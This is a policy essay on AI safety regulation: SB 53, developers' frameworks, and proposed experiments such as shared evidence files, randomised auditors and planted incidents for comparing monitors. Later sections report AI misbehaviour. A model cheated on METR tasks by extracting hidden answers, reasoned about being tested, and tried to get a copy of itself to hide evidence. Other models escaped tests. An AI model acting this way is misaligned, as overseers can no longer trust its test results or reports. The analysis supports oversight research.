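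Lawmakers may have learned from companies' experience. A legislature has few ways to find out whether a safety measure is workable, and its use by several companies is fairly good evidence that it is. Less favourably, the companies may have set the limits of what lawmakers would consider. Laws would resemble existing practice in either case, so the resemblance doesn't show which explanation is right.

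The provisions that lawmakers removed are more informative. The committee's analysis lists the ways in which SB 53 had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". Some of them may reflect doubts about feasibility:

- The legislature dropped compulsory independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- It raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, which spared smaller companies the cost of the main duties.

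Others are hard to explain in that way:

- It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- It removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- It made companies' assessments of the risks from internal use confidential.
- It limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

Dropping whistleblower protections for contractors and cutting the penalty from $10 million to $1 million look more like concessions than lessons from experience, because neither of the original provisions was impractical. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

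Audits are a harder case because, although outsiders were already testing frontier models in 2025, few organisations had checked a company's compliance with its whole framework. Illinois has since made outside evaluation compulsory, which suggests that California could have kept its audit requirement, though more evaluators may have been available by the time Illinois acted.

But SB 53 became law despite opposition from some industry groups. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it further, though some of them may not have had time to respond to the latest changes. Opponents complained in 2025 about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

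The pattern CSIS found also rests on very few cases. Of the six state bills in its comparison, three had become law, two were still pending, and only SB 1047 had failed. That bill combined audits, a shutdown requirement, a new state board, duties for data centres and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, rising to 30% for repeat offences. Nobody can tell from this one veto which of these provisions led to it.

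Newsom's stated reasons don't settle it either. He complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a law whose main duties also apply only to the largest developers, though it requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

On balance, companies' practice seems to have shaped what lawmakers put into these bills, and industry opposition explains much of what they took out. This is a problem for the testbed claim, because if governments require only what companies already do, they will learn little about measures no company wants to try, such as giving an outsider the power to stop a release.

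### What changed after the Hugging Face break-in

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had warned Newsom in a letter that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

The request shows how a testbed might work. OpenAI expanded its own monitoring after the break-in, then proposed that the law require others to do the same. Lawmakers already have OpenAI's estimate of what the monitoring costs, and could ask how often it raises false alarms. The request also fits Karnofsky's observation, since OpenAI had already started doing what it wanted the law to require.

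*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports another possible motive for OpenAI's request. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that compulsory monitoring would raise costs for smaller competitors and could give OpenAI a "moat", though he thought the rules might also be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not. A regulator would want cost figures from a much smaller developer before deciding which companies the rules should cover.

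OpenAI has also shifted its position on audits. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company supported bills to create a framework for independent safety assessments and set standards for AI auditors. Newsom has since signed laws on both subjects, but a framework or register does not by itself require developers to hire an assessor or auditor.

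On 18 November, the Governor of California published recommendations that go well beyond current law. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting each write its own, and would require independent testing during training, development and release. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut down a model. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

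These plans are the best evidence that governments will consider measures that go beyond companies' practice. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework gives an outsider the power to veto a release or shut down a model. CSIS, whose analysis ended in June 2026, concluded that shutdown requirements had lost support, but Newsom proposed one five months later. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in between, and his announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

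But the plans are still only recommendations, and they could lose their strictest provisions before becoming law, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act did. The governor's announcement also does not justify the new powers by comparing developers' frameworks. The incidents seem to have convinced officials that the existing approach was too weak, but that does not show that shutdown orders or state standards would have prevented the incidents.

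Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He may be right that the bill would have given OpenAI more duties, but nobody can observe what the company's agents would have done if Newsom had signed it.

Companies also disagree about what they want. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the public positions of five developers:

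| Developer | Government's role before a release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could block dangerous models | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random |
| OpenAI | An existing federal centre would test models; no position on blocking them | Independent audits |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to a new supervised body | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
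| Microsoft (2023 proposal) | A regulator would license models | Testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | No review before release, but companies would share partly trained models | No mention of audits |

If companies do set the limits of regulation, those limits depend a good deal on which companies lawmakers listen to. A legislature that followed Anthropic's proposal would create a power that no American state law yet contains, while one that followed Meta's would drop pre-release reviews entirely. These are policy positions, not results, so regulators can't learn from them which approach would prevent more harm.

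### SB 53 as a source of evidence

In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 on different grounds. They accept that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules, but argue that the law will help them learn. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the developers' claims. Congress and other governments can then learn from California's experience.

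The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, reaches a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. On this view, lawmakers were right not to choose between the frameworks, because they had no good basis for choosing.

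That is a reasonable defence of the law, but how much anyone can learn from it depends on what developers have to disclose. In SB 53's first year, the public material has consisted of companies' frameworks and the reports they publish with new models. The law requires large developers to summarise in these reports their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outsiders were involved and what else they did to follow their frameworks. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

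These documents can show what a developer promised and how it judged its own models. They are much less useful for comparing developers, because the law does not require common tests or a common measure of how well safeguards work. Two companies could each report that their safeguards were adequate after testing them in different ways. The confidential summaries of risks from internal use and the incident reports have not given the public a way to make this comparison either.

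A requirement to explain changes could be more revealing. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should make it easier to tell whether a change reflects something the developer learned or a retreat from its earlier commitments. The requirement may not cover the most interesting changes, however. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for legal requirements, and a company that does this might argue that the state requires an explanation only when that document changes.

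Public checking is also weaker than the report's slogan, "trust but verify", might suggest. Without compulsory audits, the state depends heavily on whistleblowers and on what companies choose to show it. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to get better at evaluating models, and has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

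Three contributors to the Carnegie report joined organisations with an interest in these decisions after finishing their work on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert group that Newsom commissioned, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the state office that receives reports under SB 53.

In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to CSIS, the draft has the same core requirements as the state laws and would override state laws on AI development for three years. CSIS sees this as a sign that state experiments are informing national policy. But if the draft passed in this form, it could end those experiments before anyone knew whether Illinois's mandatory evaluations had worked better than California's optional ones.

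## How the differences could be made informative

Developers already treat similar risks differently, but nobody designed those differences so that outsiders could learn from them. The Carnegie Endowment argues in its November 2026 report that SB 53 is supposed to generate evidence for later rules, but the law lets every developer choose its own tests. Regulators could learn much more by comparing the results of applying different frameworks to the same evidence, or by changing one safeguard while keeping the rest the same.

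### Giving every developer the same evidence

If one developer announces that its model has crossed a threshold and another doesn't, outsiders usually can't tell whether the difference comes from the models, the tests, the wording of the thresholds, or the companies' tolerance for doubt.

Bank regulators had a similar problem. Banks must hold capital against possible losses, and riskier assets require more of it. Many large banks estimate the risk with their own models, so a bank that reports low risk may have safe assets or an optimistic model. The Basel Committee (2013), which sets international standards for bank regulation, published the results of an exercise in which 15 banks assessed a hypothetical portfolio of traded assets.

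A larger study of lending followed in July. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared 32 major banks' risk estimates for governments, companies and other banks. The 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how likely the borrowers were to default and how much a lender would then lose.

These disagreements affect a bank's capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its assets after weighting them for risk. A bank with $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10%. It would report 12% if its model put the same assets at $83 billion, and 8% if the model put them at $125 billion. The committee found that differences in banks' practices could move some outliers' ratios this far in either direction, although most banks fell within a narrower range. It also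 found that most of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from differences in what they owned.

Estimates varied least for companies and most for governments. The committee suggested that a shortage of data might partly explain the variation, because the borrowers in the exercise rarely default. AI catastrophes are rarer still, so developers' judgements about them could easily vary more.

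An AI regulator could compile a file on one model, with its test results and planned safeguards, and send it to every developer. The people who normally make such decisions would apply their own framework and report what it required. Suppose that the file describes a trial in which 12% of novices completed a dangerous laboratory task with the internet alone and 18% did so with the model. Another group used the best AI models of 2023, and 15% of them succeeded. Three invented frameworks have these rules:

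- Framework A requires stronger safeguards unless the developer can rule out a gain of 10 percentage points over the internet alone.
- Framework B requires them if the best estimate is a gain of at least 5 points over the models of 2023.
- Framework C requires them if the gain over the internet alone is statistically significant.

The regulator can then change one part of the file at a time:

| Evidence in the file | Gain over the internet alone (95% interval) | A | B | C |
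|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with about 150 people per group | 6 points (−2 to 14) | Strengthen | No change | No change |
| Same percentages, about 1,100 people per group | 6 points (3 to 9) | No change | No change | Strengthen |
| More capable model (25% succeed), about 150 people per group | 13 points (4 to 22) | Strengthen | Strengthen | Strengthen |

The larger trial reverses the decisions under A and C, even though the model's helpfulness hasn't changed, because doubt is a reason to act under A but a reason to wait under C. B differs because its baseline is the models of 2023, and the gain over them is only 3 points in the first two rows.

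The exercise would show how far the frameworks differ in practice and which clauses cause the difference. That would help anyone trying to set common thresholds, as Anterola and colleagues propose. The exercise couldn't show which decision would prevent more harm.

Companies could answer too cautiously for the exercise to be useful. A company loses nothing by promising to delay an imaginary model, whereas Karnofsky felt enormous pressure when real models came close to Anthropic's thresholds. The regulator should therefore compare the answers with what each company did when it had similar evidence about its own models. It should also send the same file to two teams in one company. If the teams disagree as often as two companies do, much of the apparent difference between frameworks is probably inconsistency within companies.

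### Changing one requirement at a time

An exercise on paper doesn't show how well a safeguard works once a company adopts it. Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011), in *Randomizing Law*, argue that governments should assign people, companies or jurisdictions to different legal rules at random, as medical researchers assign patients to treatments. They compare much of the usual policy research to a drug study whose participants choose between the medicine and the placebo. The comparison fits voluntary frameworks well, because developers choose their own safeguards.

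Governments had run randomised trials of policy since 1968, mainly in social services and criminal justice, but had almost never varied the duties of ordinary companies in fields such as securities law. Abramowicz and colleagues want agencies to explain their choices in "randomization impact statements". They also propose self-executing laws, in which the result of a trial automatically determines what the law requires next. Legislators who disagree about the facts might vote for such a law because each expects the trial to prove them right.

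Regulators could require the same minimum safeguards of every AI developer and vary only the requirements above that minimum. Suppose a legislature wants outside experts to attack every developer's safeguards each quarter, but there are only enough experts to begin with four of the twelve developers. A lottery could decide which four start in January, which in July and which the following January. Until July, regulators could compare the first four with the eight still waiting, since an event such as the publication of a new jailbreak in March could affect all twelve.

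A separate team would measure how long each company's safeguards hold out, and the companies would report their costs. The results would show whether the requirement improves safeguards at companies that did not volunteer for it. China's policy trials, by comparison, often failed to show whether a policy would work in poorer counties. The results would be misleading if companies copied the improvements before the requirement applied to them.

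Chance is a bigger problem with so few companies. Abramowicz and colleagues explain that random groups become more alike as they get larger, even in ways researchers cannot observe. If four of the twelve developers are unusually careful and a lottery splits the twelve into two groups of six, only 420 of the 924 possible splits put two careful developers in each group. More than half the time, one group would start with more of the careful developers than the other.

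Regulators can get round this by randomising something that each developer has in large numbers, such as sessions in which AI agents work inside the company. Researchers could plant simulated incidents in these sessions and randomly assign each one to one of two monitoring systems. If the systems catch 80% and 90% of planted incidents, the number each needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is

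n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1] / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

Comparing frameworks by the catastrophes that occur under them would take thousands of developer-years, but a large company might finish this test in days. Because the researchers plant the incidents, they also know how many there are to find, which they can't learn from incident reports. The test would still mislead if real incidents were harder to spot than planted ones, and it compares two monitoring systems rather than two frameworks.

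### What changed when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Regulators also need to know whether they can trust the people who check a developer's work. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that their reliability can depend heavily on who chooses and pays them.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants that might pollute heavily to commission a yearly environmental audit. An auditor whose reports proved inaccurate could lose its certificate, and no auditor could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose and paid their own auditors, and could reportedly buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the measurements cost at most plants, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

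Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to audits by private firms. They chose half the plants in each region at random and changed four things there:

- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had assigned to it at random.
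- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often only just within it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

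The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, improved most. The researchers measured the pollution itself as well as the paperwork, so they had a kind of evidence about effectiveness that nobody has for safety frameworks.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but it does not come from random assignment. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

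An AI regulator could require outside assessment of every developer, but let some developers choose their assessor and assign one to the others. A different team would then repeat a randomly chosen part of each assessment to check for errors. If the assessors chosen by developers made more errors in the developers' favour than the assigned assessors did, the regulator would have good reason to assign all of them.

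Money may matter less here than in Gujarat. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it free access to their models. But an assessor that needs a company's permission for access still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A legal right of access would remove that reason, but paying assessors from a central pool would not.

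The design also needs something a second team can check. In Gujarat, an inspector could return to the same chimney with an instrument, but no instrument measures whether catastrophic risk is "low". Repeat checks would have to cover narrower facts, such as whether monitoring was on during a given week or how long a jailbreak took. With only a handful of qualified assessors, random assignment might also leave the regulator little choice.

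### Saying in advance what failure would look like

After a test goes badly, a developer can often find a reason to still call its safeguard adequate. To address this problem among officials, Campbell proposed that they announce in advance when they would give up on one policy and what they would try next. Developers could do the same for each important safeguard.

A developer might file a prediction, with 90% confidence, that expert testers will not find a universal jailbreak for its biological safeguards within 40 hours. It would also promise to restrict the model to vetted users within a week if the testers succeed. The regulator would compare the prediction with the result, without varying anything itself, to find out whether the developer knows how good its safeguards are.

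Forecasters use the Brier score for such comparisons. It is the average of (p − x)², where p is the predicted probability of failure and x is 1 if the safeguard failed and 0 if it held. Lower scores are better. Suppose two developers each predict the chance of failure for ten safeguards, and three safeguards fail at each company. The first developer predicted 10% every time, so its score is (3 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.25. The second predicted 30% every time, so its score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. The first developer has a worse score because it was overconfident, even though its safeguards failed no more often than the second's.

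A developer could get an excellent score by building useless safeguards and predicting that they would all fail, so the regulator should publish the safeguards' failure rate beside the score. Developers could also choose easy questions, so the regulator should set at least some of the questions and ask every developer the same ones.

Testers and developers also need to agree beforehand how to score awkward results. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimates depended on how it treated the cheating:

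| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. If a framework had set a threshold at 100 hours, the choice of scoring rule could have determined whether the model crossed it, and a developer that chose the rule afterwards could have picked the result it preferred.

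Developers should accompany their predictions about safeguards with a log of every change to the framework. Each entry would record the old and new wording, the evidence behind the change, and whether the developer had said in advance that such evidence would lead it to revise the rule. The log would also show what became of unfinished work. When Anthropic dropped the cyber threshold it had put off defining, for example, it would have had to state whether it had found a threshold unnecessary, unworkable or merely difficult to write.

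SB 53's requirement that developers justify material changes to their frameworks is a start, but a company can satisfy it with a vague paragraph. A more detailed log of changes and the reasons for them would help show whether frameworks change because developers have learned something, provided that someone can compare the stated reasons with the company's internal records.

### Assessors inside the companies

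Outsiders have recently gained access to some of those records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The update says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

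The terms were weaker in METR's earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the assessment as robust formal oversight.

The new arrangement produced its first large report within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning themselves.

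OpenAI's chief executive promised similar access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. Transluce details its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research describes a longer project in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes terms for all four assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

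| Assessor | Subject | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including the effect of AI on research | Employee-like access; no veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
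| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | At first, selected records from that one run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

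Some of the smaller terms matter as much as the length of the visit. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its findings unredacted.

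Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws, but if the assessor reports only on the repaired version, a regulator won't see evidence that the original safeguard failed.

These projects should produce useful information about each company. They can't yet support a comparison, because the assessors are investigating different subjects with different access. If Apollo finds more problems at OpenAI than METR finds at Anthropic, the cause could be a difference between the companies, the assessors or the terms of the assessments.

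A shared protocol would set the same core questions, required records, scoring rules and time limit for every developer. METR tried something close to this in its pilot earlier in 2026. Four developers each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they monitored those models. METR designed the exercise to recur at intervals, not only when a company releases a model.

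Assessors should also swap developers. Suppose that assessor X finds 12 problems at developer A and assessor Y finds 6 at developer B, so B looks twice as safe. After they swap, X finds 10 problems at B and Y finds 7 at A. The developers' averages differ by 1.5 problems (9.5 at A and 8 at B), while the assessors' averages differ by 4.5 (11 for X and 6.5 for Y), so most of the original gap came from the assessors.

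The comparison would still fail if developers gave evaluators unequal access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed Apollo's project, which could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. A regulator that relied on such reports might conclude that a developer had no problems when the evaluator had lacked the access to find them. The regulator could avoid some of these errors by setting the minimum access itself and receiving every report unredacted, even if the public sees less.

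The protocol also has to define its terms precisely. METR and Anthropic had extensive private data in common but still disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold.

### Ethics, small numbers and moving targets

Many people will object to experiments with protection against catastrophe, since those who might die have not agreed to take part. This objection rules out some designs, such as choosing at random which developers may leave their most dangerous models unprotected. But a common evidence file and planted incidents don't reduce anyone's protection, and a phased requirement does no harm if there are too few assessors to start everywhere at once. Developers also already follow different policies, and the public bears the risk without learning much from it.

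The difficult case is when a regulator could impose a requirement on everyone immediately but delays it for some companies to create a comparison. That delay would be hard to justify unless well-informed people disagreed about whether the requirement helps. For example, they might disagree about a monitoring system that catches more incidents but produces more false alarms than staff can handle. Any such trial should have a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly doing worse.

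No method fully makes up for the small number of developers. Random assignment within companies can test a filter, a monitoring system or a way of choosing assessors, but not a whole framework. A regulator would have to assemble a rule from parts that researchers had tested separately, and the parts might interact. For instance, staff who trust a strong filter may pay less attention to monitoring results.

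Models will also change before some studies end, as they did during the 2025 laboratory trial. If two monitoring systems run side by side, a new model affects both, so the comparison remains fair. The result can still go out of date, because a later model may evade the system that worked better. Short tests that researchers repeat with each major model are therefore more useful than one long study. A test with 196 planted incidents per system is easy to repeat, unlike an eight-week laboratory trial.

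Companies will learn to do well on whatever the regulator measures, much as Gujarat's auditors learned to report readings just inside the limit. The trial there made cheating harder because everyone knew about the 20% chance of a repeat reading without knowing which plants the agency would visit. The researchers also measured pollution in a separate survey about six months after the last audit. An AI regulator could likewise keep some tests secret and compare their results with a measure that carries no penalties.

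Keeping a test secret works less well if the model may notice it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Test results are also still surrogate outcomes, however well the tests are guarded.

### When a comparison is worth running

Before paying for any of these studies, a regulator can ask whether some possible result would change the rule. Decision theorists call the answer the value of information:

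value of a study = expected net benefit of deciding after it − expected net benefit of deciding now

Imagine a requirement for stronger monitoring that would cost the industry $50 million a year. The regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that the monitoring works well and prevents $100 million of damage a year, and a 40% chance that it prevents only $10 million. The expected net benefit of imposing the requirement now, in millions of dollars, is

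0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 − 50 = 14

So without a study, the regulator would impose it. Now suppose that a study would give the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the monitoring works. After a bad result, the chance that the monitoring works well would fall to 27% and the expected benefit to about $35 million, which is less than the cost. The regulator would then impose the requirement only after a good result, and the expected net benefit would be

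0.6 × 0.8 × (100 − 50) + 0.4 × 0.2 × (10 − 50) = 20.8

The study is worth $6.8 million for each year that the rule would last, minus its own cost and any harm from waiting for it.

If the regulator had started out 95% sure that the monitoring worked, a bad result would have reduced its confidence only to 83%. The expected benefit would still have been about $84 million, so the regulator would have imposed the requirement whatever the study found, and the same study would have been worth nothing for that decision.

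The common evidence file can inform the regulator's decision if the regulator would write a standard baseline into law when the developers' answers diverge and take no action when they agree. Watching whole frameworks until one group has fewer catastrophes would not inform that decision, because no useful result would arrive in time.

A self-executing law of the kind Abramowicz and colleagues propose would make legislators apply the test before they vote, because they would have to write down which result leads to which rule. Abramowicz and colleagues suspect that a legislator who refuses to support such a trial may have another agenda. But when the risk is catastrophic, a legislator can have a more respectable reason to refuse, since a safeguard may be worth requiring even if it has only a small chance of working. Legislators who believe this should argue for the safeguard on those grounds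 and spend the research money on a question whose answer could change their minds.
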